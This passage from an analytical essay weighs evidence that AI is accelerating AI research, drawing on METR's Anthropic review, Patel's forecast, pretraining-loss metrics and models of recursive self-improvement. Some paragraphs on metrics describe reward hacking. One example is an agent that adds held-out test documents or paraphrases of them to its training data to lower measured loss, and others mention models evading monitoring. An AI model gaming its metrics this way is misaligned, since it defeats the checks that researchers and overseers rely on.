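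| 3 times | 9 times | 3 times |

The exponent matters as much as the data. With fixed compute, doubling the rate would take about 2.7 times the effort if effort had an exponent of 0.7, and about ten times if the exponent were 0.3.

Linch takes a figure of about ten from Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster and METR researcher who neither worked on the Anthropic assessment nor saw the unredacted version. She published her estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) on 6 November, a week before Patel's essay. She starts from the fact that models improve through more training compute and better algorithms, and that AI has sped up only the algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress and training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra's figure for this step is 2.5 to 3,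 which she widens to between 2 and 3 because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

Next she assumes that research labour and experimental compute are about equally important, as in the formula above, and squares the result, which gives between four and nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so researchers need more help to keep up the new pace. Her final estimate is perhaps ten times, which she calls very uncertain.

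A claim of ten times the labour is stronger than a claim of ten times the staff, because ten people get in one another's way and some have to wait for others. Cotra instead asks readers to imagine that every Anthropic researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world.

She is surprised by how well this agrees with Anthropic's staff, who informally report that internal models speed them up about twelve times. Relying on that agreement would be a mistake.

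In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because METR's own research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers about how much AI helps them.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to use the amount of code researchers produce to estimate how much AI has increased their productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) did not conclude that they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But he calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion. AI-written code can easily be longer than necessary, in which case the true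 figure would be lower.

The strongest challenge to the large estimates concerns the assumption that compute is fixed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has good reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but Tadepalli is concerned with the compute used for experiments.

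Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to the extra compute. The result assumes that compute won't become much more expensive as Anthropic adds more of it. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary by an AI model, Tadepalli concedes that this assumption is probably false, and that AI deserves more of the credit if the cost rises steeply.

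If he is right about the compute, Cotra would not need the squaring in her second step, and her estimate of four to nine times the labour would fall to two to three times. It is less clear whether AI's share of the credit should fall too. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments only because AI had made the experiments worth running, then without AI it would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra compute, and the whole increase should count towards the research speed-up. The distinction matters more for the future, because a laboratory can't keep doubling its experimental compute as easily as it can start more agents.

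### Redactions, motives and the word "self"

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal, and included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

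The redactions make the claim about AI's share harder to check than the claim that progress has accelerated. Readers can see the AECI estimates and the range around them, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, as Cotra notes. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, since METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

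The blogger invertedpassion (2026), writing about METR's report in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, gives two reasons for caution. One is the redactions, and the other is that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to accelerate. invertedpassion still argues that a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way, partly through the business of building practice environments for models, which AI agents now help to make. Specialist companies hire experts to design realistic tasks, such as a cross-border buyout with documents and spreadsheets, and laboratories buy thousands of these environments.

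Anthropic also had a reason to play the acceleration down. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, and in a public document in August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

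Anthropic would have had little reason to understate its acceleration in August if it wanted to exaggerate it for investors. By early November, though, it was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The share offering is a good reason to be careful about whether the figure is 1.4 or 2. Dismissing the acceleration altogether would require supposing that Anthropic had misled METR's staff for eleven weeks and that OpenAI's success rates had risen for some other reason.

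Salvaggio is the only critic here who addresses Patel by name. He quotes Patel as predicting that the world is "a couple of months away" from AIs as good as the best human AI researchers, but omits the "couple of years" that Patel put first, and so presents Patel's earliest date as his forecast. Salvaggio also describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors and calls its report "commissioned by Anthropic". The word "commissioned" could mislead, because Anthropic invited METR in but METR takes no payment for its work, as Chan and Huamani explain, although it accepts access and free use of models.

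His worry about independence still has some merit. METR needs the laboratories' permission to do this kind of work, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. However, METR had said in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it said that the August report understated the acceleration. Dependence on access might make METR's judgments a little too favourable to the laboratories, but it is a weak reason to think that METR found an acceleration that did not exist.

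Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Something has to produce the signal used to judge whether a system has improved, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. People currently do much of this. He adds that the agents in a swarm are copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

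METR's estimate measures how fast a laboratory of people and AIs is moving together, and a research speed-up of 1.7 requires no "self", so this objection doesn't apply to it. The objection does bear on what would happen as people withdrew from the process, and therefore on whether a speed-up could turn into an explosion.

Linch draws a conclusion from the models' weaknesses that is more favorable to Patel's argument. Current systems can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't yet run a medium-sized internet business or a podcast on their own. If they are speeding up AI research this much, Linch reasons, then AI research must be more like mathematics than like running a business. That would explain why Patel's commenter Jim sees no such speed-up in his own job. But the speed-up could also come from the parts of AI research that most resemble mathematics, such as writing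 code to a specification, while the rest of the work is as messy as Jim's.

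## Whether AI research can be checked the way mathematics can

Patel compared AI research with mathematics six days before Linch did, to predict how AI research might advance. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can make thousands of attempts at a theorem and keep the one that works. If a laboratory can score new ways of building AI as easily and reliably, AI research might advance as suddenly as mathematics has.

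### From four-digit sums to the Riemann hypothesis

Two years before the essay, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why language models trained on such a wide range of text never connected ideas from different fields to make a discovery. Patel writes that they now do this in mathematics, and that they have produced hundreds of important results that leading researchers had sought for decades.

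Patel's account of AI's progress in mathematics starts with a 2023 model that could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a school competition, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Early in 2026 they solved open problems posed by Paul Erdős. People could still play that down, because perhaps nobody had tried those problems or a similar solution was already in the literature, but the Navier–Stokes solution was harder to play down. The mathematician Daniel Litt had given much the same account two months before Patel. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Litt found it hard to imagine the trend continuing for another year but expected that it would.

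The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's system proved that, under a smooth external force, such a flow can blow up, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The result is a counterexample, and Patel concedes that AI has made most of its progress in work of this kind and much less in coming up with new theories.

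How much the system benefited from earlier human work is disputed. According to a post in *anaguma's Shortform*, a running LessWrong page begun in 2024, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had released computer-checked proofs for related problems. Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained its model on their Codex sessions, which held all their drafts. If so, the 88 hours the system took don't include the two mathematicians' year of work. Their released proofs could have helped the system even without that training.

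On 20 November, a week after Patel's essay, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This proof adds to Patel's case because it came from a different company. It also established that a famous conjecture was true, which shows that AI's successes on the most famous problems are not all counterexamples. Nobody could read its 17 million lines, so it is an extreme case of checking without understanding. But Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, so the proof is weaker evidence than Navier–Stokes of what AI can do alone.

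### Recipes and the transformer

Patel thinks this kind of search will be worth even more to AI laboratories than to mathematicians. One of AI's recent results concerns how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians care about such a question mainly because it might lead to a new theory. A laboratory would welcome an equivalent result, such as a small change that made training 2% cheaper, even if it led to no new theory. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years.

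Sholto Douglas's main example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Many people had already seen that attention, which lets a model draw directly on distant parts of a text, could carry information across long passages and let researchers train models in parallel. Douglas therefore argues that someone could have designed the transformer two years earlier. Translation had established tests, so anyone who tried the design would soon have known that it worked.

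The example shows that a very valuable idea can come from recombining known parts. It is less clear how easily anyone could have found this one in 2015, when many other combinations must have looked just as promising. Douglas hasn't finished his blog post making the argument, so other researchers can't check the details.

Persistence helps when there are many combinations to try, but attempts in AI research take more resources than attempts at a proof. A bad architecture wastes a training run, while a bad proof wastes only the time it took to write and check. Small training runs can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 calculations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. An agent that tried it only at the smaller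 size might discard it, and the larger test takes 100,000 times as much computation. Davidson thinks the effect on an explosion would be small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress. But this dependence on scale still makes testing a design much less like checking a proof in Lean, which gives the same answer whatever the budget.

### Who asks the questions

In an essay about mathematics that wasn't a response to Patel, Toby Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate proof, but sees very little evidence yet that it can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields. Patel calls the essay great, but argues that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so that ability must matter less than people suppose.

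Patel's answer is good if someone else can supply the questions. In mathematics, Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute put the Navier–Stokes problem on its list of prize problems in 2000. In AI research, Patel thinks one question will be enough for a long time, namely whether a given recipe trains a better model. An AI could work on that for years without thinking of a new question, if people can define "better" in a form a computer can score.

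### A metric that nobody can game

Cindy Wu criticised this proviso in a post on X answering Patel, which Farrens read out in the conversation of 24 November. She wrote that Patel "conveniently sweeps under the rug" the need for somebody to define a metric before an AI can improve on it. Even if the metric resists gaming, developers still need data and practice environments, and she thinks these are what make a metric good. Wu considers this "most of the game of making AGI". She argues that developers have to turn fuzzy concepts into formal objects that a system can optimise without cheating, and that mistakes in doing so cause them problems later. In her view, Patel skips the hard problem by saying that AI will automate the data.

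Wu mentions Goodharting and reward hacking. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reward hacking happens when an AI finds a way to score well that its designers did not intend. Suppose a laboratory rewards an agent for lowering a model's loss on a thousand documents held out of the training data. The agent finds copies on the web and adds them to the training data. The model now predicts those documents almost perfectly but is no better at anything else. The laboratory can filter out exact copies, but then the agent might add paraphrases, and somebody has to notice this and decide which paraphrases are too close to the originals.

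Even mathematics has a version of this problem. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, describes a feeling among mathematicians that proofs have always been a proxy for their true goal of furthering human understanding. An AI-generated proof that adds to nobody's understanding is a worse proxy, even if it is correct. Sanderson wants mathematicians to give academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as proofs.

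Patel could reply that an AI laboratory does not need anyone to understand its recipes. But it does need a generally capable model, and it uses metrics as a proxy for general capability, as proofs used to be a proxy for understanding. Although Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, no program can guarantee that a model with a better score is more intelligent.

### Patel's yardsticks

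Patel split Wu's objection into two questions, whether there are metrics that capture general progress and whether anyone can produce the data that makes AIs better at them. For the first, he suggested measuring an AI's loss on text held out of training, how quickly it masters a new video game, how quickly an AI that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity, and how many open problems in mathematics an AI can solve.

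Some of these tests would be much more useful to an automated researcher than others. Video games are promising because people learn new ones much faster than current AIs do, and developers can keep making more. An agent could still exploit the test by training on thousands of similar games, so the laboratory would have to check how new each game was.

Passing the relativity test would be very impressive, but almost every model would fail it completely. A model trained on texts up to 1700 would have Newton's laws of motion but none of the later work on electricity, magnetism or curved geometry that Einstein drew on. A researcher comparing two recipes needs a test on which the slightly better one gets a slightly higher score.

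AI already does very well at open mathematics problems, which is a weakness of using them as a metric. If Patel is right that a system this good at mathematics still can't edit his videos, a model can improve a lot on this metric without becoming generally capable.

Patel's strongest reply is that the laboratory is looking for a better learning method, and such methods often work far beyond the test they were built for, as the transformer and reasoning models did. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that a neural network trained on chess generalises badly to Go, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that mastered chess, can master Go too. A laboratory could therefore accept an imperfect metric when it searches for a learning method, then use the method that scores best to train new models on quite different tasks, where most tricks that exploited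 the original metric would fail.

This answers only part of Wu's objection. A method that learns well will still learn the wrong thing from the wrong data or rewards, so somebody has to get those right for each fuzzy goal. The search for methods also still needs a metric good enough for choosing which of two methods to keep.

### Where pretraining progress came from

Farrens told Patel that he still didn't understand where the data would come from. Patel replied that the people who improve training data are machine learning researchers, who need no expertise in any other field. He cited a study he had done with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, maybe as much as $100,000.

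*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, separates improvements in data from improvements in model recipes, which cover the architecture and how developers train it. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one published recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections run from web pages linked by Reddit users to a carefully filtered selection from the whole web. Patel and Han trained small models on different pairings, such as an old recipe with new data, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

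A model trained on the 2025 data needed a twelfth of the computing power to reach the same score as one trained on the 2019 data. The 2025 recipe cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. These figures are rough. The study's estimate is that new data and a new recipe together made training 1.57 times as efficient each year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the two separate savings would give about 44 times.

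*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued for the same conclusion, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* had raised the possibility that better data explained most software progress.

Patel overstated the study when he described it to Farrens. He said it ran to 2026 and that the main improvements were better filtering and better synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training. The study ends in 2025, and he and Han did not test synthetic data. Most of their collections were selected from the same web crawl, and according to the write-up, researchers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far by selecting from it.

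The study found a gain from data more than three times as large as the gain from recipes, which supports Wu on the importance of data. It also makes the transformer, an architecture, look like a less typical example of progress than Patel's essay implies. But the study supports Patel on who could do the work because, as Greenblatt pointed out, many of the past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could test simply by training a model on each version and seeing which does better. An AI that filters web pages this way does not need to know any chemistry or law.

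But Patel and Han also ran into the problem with metrics in their study. They could not compare their models by loss on a fixed text, because a model trained on similar text has an advantage. They had to use benchmarks, which gave odd results. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored much worse than those trained on the older collection of web pages. Patel and Han suspect this was because the questions were about ordinary English prose. One recipe, NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 on the benchmarks in the largest runs but better on held-out loss.

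An automated researcher that trusted the benchmarks would have dropped both. Patel and Han caught the anomalies because they knew what was in the Pile and had a second measure to compare with the first. An AI might learn this kind of judgement about metrics too, but Wu says Patel leaves it out.

The small size of the experiments limits what anyone can conclude from them. The largest runs used 10^19 calculations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That ceiling is ten million times higher, and even a model well below it would use far more calculations than those in the study. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything. They also argue that better recipes have mattered most by making huge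 training runs possible, an effect that small runs can't show.

Above all, the study covers only pretraining, while its write-up attributes a great many of the last two years' gains to reinforcement learning, which uses Wu's practice environments. Choosing which web pages to keep is much easier to test than defining a good legal memo and rewarding a model for writing one.

### OpenAI's loss record

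In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published nine days after Patel's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for setting safety standards, and was not answering Patel. But his view of AI fits Patel's argument, since he regards most techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

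GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The breakthroughs in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If these losses use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model would be as uncertain about each token as about a coin toss.

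Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving. Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which measured the rate of improvement by fitting two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later one.

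A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that models are gaining intelligence seven times as fast. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not in proportion to it. Loss also does not show in advance what a model will be able to do. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI has now made a rough prediction of that kind for the range from 0.68 to 0.70, although the word "transformative" leaves room for argument about whether it came true.

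The acceleration may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The loss might have dropped because OpenAI fixed its problems and applied a backlog of human ideas with more computing power. gw does not insist on this explanation but thinks METR should have included it among the possibilities. If it is right, the steep part of the curve shows a company catching up, and nobody should expect that pace to continue.

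Anthropic's figures make it less likely that a catch-up at OpenAI is the full explanation. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than the company's best public model. However, one model is weak evidence, and each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

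In his blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data. He adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

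A new tokenizer can change a model's average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 250. The average loss is 1 if the tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, but 1.25 if the tokenizer produces 200 longer ones. A change like this could hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early part of the curve too flat, but it could not easily explain a steep fall that began in 2026. People have to settle such details before calling loss "extremely verifiable", as Patel does. A laboratory can avoid most of them in its own experiments by keeping its tokenizer and test text fixed.

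### What loss leaves out

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Patel's argument depends on loss working as a research tool, so Kaplan agrees with him on this point. Kaplan criticizes using loss as the basis for a safety limit, but some of his criticisms also apply to Patel's argument.

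The main limitation of loss as a measure is that it does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The table shows four OpenAI models and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
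| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, differed little in loss, so OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. Over roughly the same years, by Patel's account, AI went from doing sums unreliably to winning a gold medal at the Olympiad, so loss hardly changed during most of the progress in mathematics that so impressed him. Loss did fall before the most spectacular results of 2026, which fits Pachocki's belief that better pretraining made them possible.

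An automated researcher that optimized only for loss would have had no reason to invent reasoning models, because letting a model think step by step does not lower its loss. OpenAI's researchers had to decide that solving harder problems was worth pursuing in its own right. This was in a sense a new research question, and it turned out to be more valuable than many ways of lowering loss.

Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game, but he means a different kind of gaming than Wu does. A company subject to a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could change its training to raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A laboratory that uses loss to choose between recipes has no such motive, so this objection is weaker against Patel than against Pachocki.

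Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan does not mention Wu, but this is a good example of the costly fixes she warned about, at a leading laboratory with every reason to get its environments right.

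Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Patel also proposes several metrics, and an automated researcher would find it harder to cheat on all of them than on one. Somebody would still have to decide what to do when the metrics conflicted. For example, GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it on capability, so a researcher who went by loss alone would have picked the weaker model.

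## Whether faster research would compound and reach ordinary work

Even an AI that always picked the better of two recipes might not set off an AI research explosion, because later improvements can take more work to find than earlier ones. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea in 1965, reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, progress would slow down even if AI did all of the research.

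### How fast ideas get harder to find

Whether research compounds depends largely on the returns to software research, which Eth and Davidson (2025) call *r* in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The value of *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software becomes more efficient when a model of a given ability takes less computing power to train. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

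Suppose AIs do all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many of them on the same chips. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so the pace stays the same. For other values of *r*, the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work, which gives:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

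If the last doubling took six months and *r* is 1.2, the next two take 5.3 and 4.8 months, and research keeps speeding up. If *r* is 0.7, they take 8.1 and 10.9 months, and research slows down.

An *r* above 1 isn't enough for Patel's prediction, though, because he expects about six years' worth of progress in one. At one doubling every six months, six years of software progress is 12 doublings. Even with an *r* of 1.2, those would take 41 months if the first took six months. To fit them into a year, research would already have to be moving much faster when the AIs took over, and the table shows how much faster.

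| *r* | Starting speed needed for 12 doublings in a year | Starting speed needed for 24 doublings in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 times the old pace | 4.3 times |
| 1 | 6 times | 12 times |
| 0.7 | 50 times | 1,800 times |

The last column allows for the part of the progress that did not come from better software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Six years of fourfold growth adds another 12 doublings, and software would have to make up for whatever part of that growth a laboratory could not fit into a single year.

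So Patel could be wrong even if *r* is above 1, because automation might speed up research only modestly at first. He could also be right if *r* is a little below 1 and the initial speedup is large enough. The necessary speedup looks out of reach if *r* is 0.7 but attainable if *r* is 1.2, since METR's figures imply that AI had already sped up Anthropic's research by about 1.7 times.

### Estimates of *r*

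Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. They assume that both triple each year, so *r* is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. They call the calibration very rough. The table keeps their assumption about effort but uses other estimates of efficiency growth from their paper, which give different values of *r*.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | *r* | Next doubling after one of six months |
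|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 19.6 months |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 6.9 months |
| Pretraining in general | 3 times | 1 | 6 months |
| All of model development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 5.5 months |
| All of model development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 4.2 months |

Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this compute out because they did not know how large the share was. Including it would make measured effort grow faster and so lower *r*, unless efficiency growth had sped up too.

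Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two ways AI progress helps AI research. More capable AIs can take over more of the tasks, and more efficient AIs get more done per chip on the tasks they already do. In his model, both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other. He finds that capability is probably improving fast enough but that efficiency is "on the knife-edge". Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than all the other parameters together.

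That 49% is a reason not to be confident either that research will compound or that it won't. It is not the probability that Patel is right, because it doesn't estimate when AI will automate research, and an acceleration that sustains itself could still be too slow to fit six years of progress into one.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that prominent defences of rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support. The spread of estimates for *r* backs his argument, but weak support for an explosion isn't evidence that progress will fade. In July METR (2026) published a note in which two of the economics paper's authors consider how an acceleration could fizzle out, including through shortages of data and of several kinds of compute. They do not find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming and "cannot rule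 out an extended and rapid acceleration".

These models also describe efficiency better than they describe intelligence. Toby Ord makes this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he says that such a model really describes a "labour explosion". A laboratory that only learned to run GPT-3 more cheaply would end up with an enormous number of GPT-3s. Ord nevertheless treats the model as a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making their successors smarter. (His equations use the letter *r* for a different quantity, but it has the same threshold at 1.)

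### The queue for chips

The doubling-time formula assumes that research effort grows in step with efficiency. That assumption may not hold, because adding researchers doesn't add chips for testing their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumed in her estimate for Anthropic, doubling the number of AI researchers with the same chips multiplies research effort by only 1.4. Even with an *r* of 1.2, a doubling that took six months would be followed by doublings that take 7.6 and 9.5 months. Research would keep accelerating only if *r* were above 2.

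However, better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a test model takes half as much to train, the same chips can run twice as many tests, so research effort grows in step with efficiency. This helps less with ideas whose benefits appear only in very large training runs, because developers keep making those runs larger.

In the September discussion that Patel hosted, Charlie O'Neill described a common view that if an agent were even 0.1% better than every human at AI research, laboratories could overcome every bottleneck by running hundreds of thousands of copies. But if a laboratory has 100,000 such agents and only enough chips for 1,000 experiments at a time, most of the agents will be waiting. They can spend the time thinking harder about which experiments to run. How much that helps depends on whether they choose experiments better than people do, and writing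 code faster would make little difference.

Nobody has a good estimate of how far extra research labour can replace compute. Two of Cunningham's co-authors tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. An easier option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Experiments already use most of laboratories' research compute. By one estimate in the paper, they took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%.

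The supply of chips isn't fixed. The paper also estimates that the total stock grows about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory that kept up with that growth would have roughly three times as many chips at the end of Patel's compressed year as at the start. That would ease the queue, but it is far smaller than the growth he imagines in the number of AI researchers.

Training a model also takes time. If a laboratory needs three months for each new model, it gets only four generations a year, and each would have to be eight times as efficient as the last to achieve 12 doublings in that year. Ord shows that capability can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely. Patel's prediction doesn't require infinite growth, however, and Ord's analysis still allows progress faster than exponential for a while. Some improvements,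 such as changes to the software around a finished model, also don't need a new training run.

So far the queue doesn't seem to have stopped research from accelerating. Mowshowitz reads METR's report on Anthropic as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence for Patel, but Anthropic was adding chips during that period and redacted details of its bottlenecks. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but a shortage of chips could prevent it from compounding.

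### Naam's case against a takeoff

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who predicted the fall in the price of solar power, published the most detailed sceptical case, *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam 2026), on 27 September. He asks whether even fully autonomous AI research would cause a runaway explosion. The essay came out almost seven weeks before Patel's, so it isn't a reply to him, and the two don't appear to have debated the question in public since.

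Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and that narrow superintelligence already exists. He objects that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks and forecasts suggest. He compares measured progress with the scenario in *AI 2027* and with METR's time horizons, which rate an AI by how long its tasks would take a person, and concludes that real progress matches neither. In the summer of 2026, agents given real research questions designed poor studies, which supports his objection. But his argument is about when AI will match the best researchers, and a delay of a few years would not stop research from compounding afterwards.

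He next argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive numbers about AI use, and that OpenAI's own data show how weak the feedback is. The 100-fold rise in the share of compute going to coding agents makes this a serious objection. If a laboratory increases an input 100-fold and its models improve only twice as fast, most of the increase has had little effect. But the share may have started close to zero, and would then still be fairly small after a 100-fold rise.

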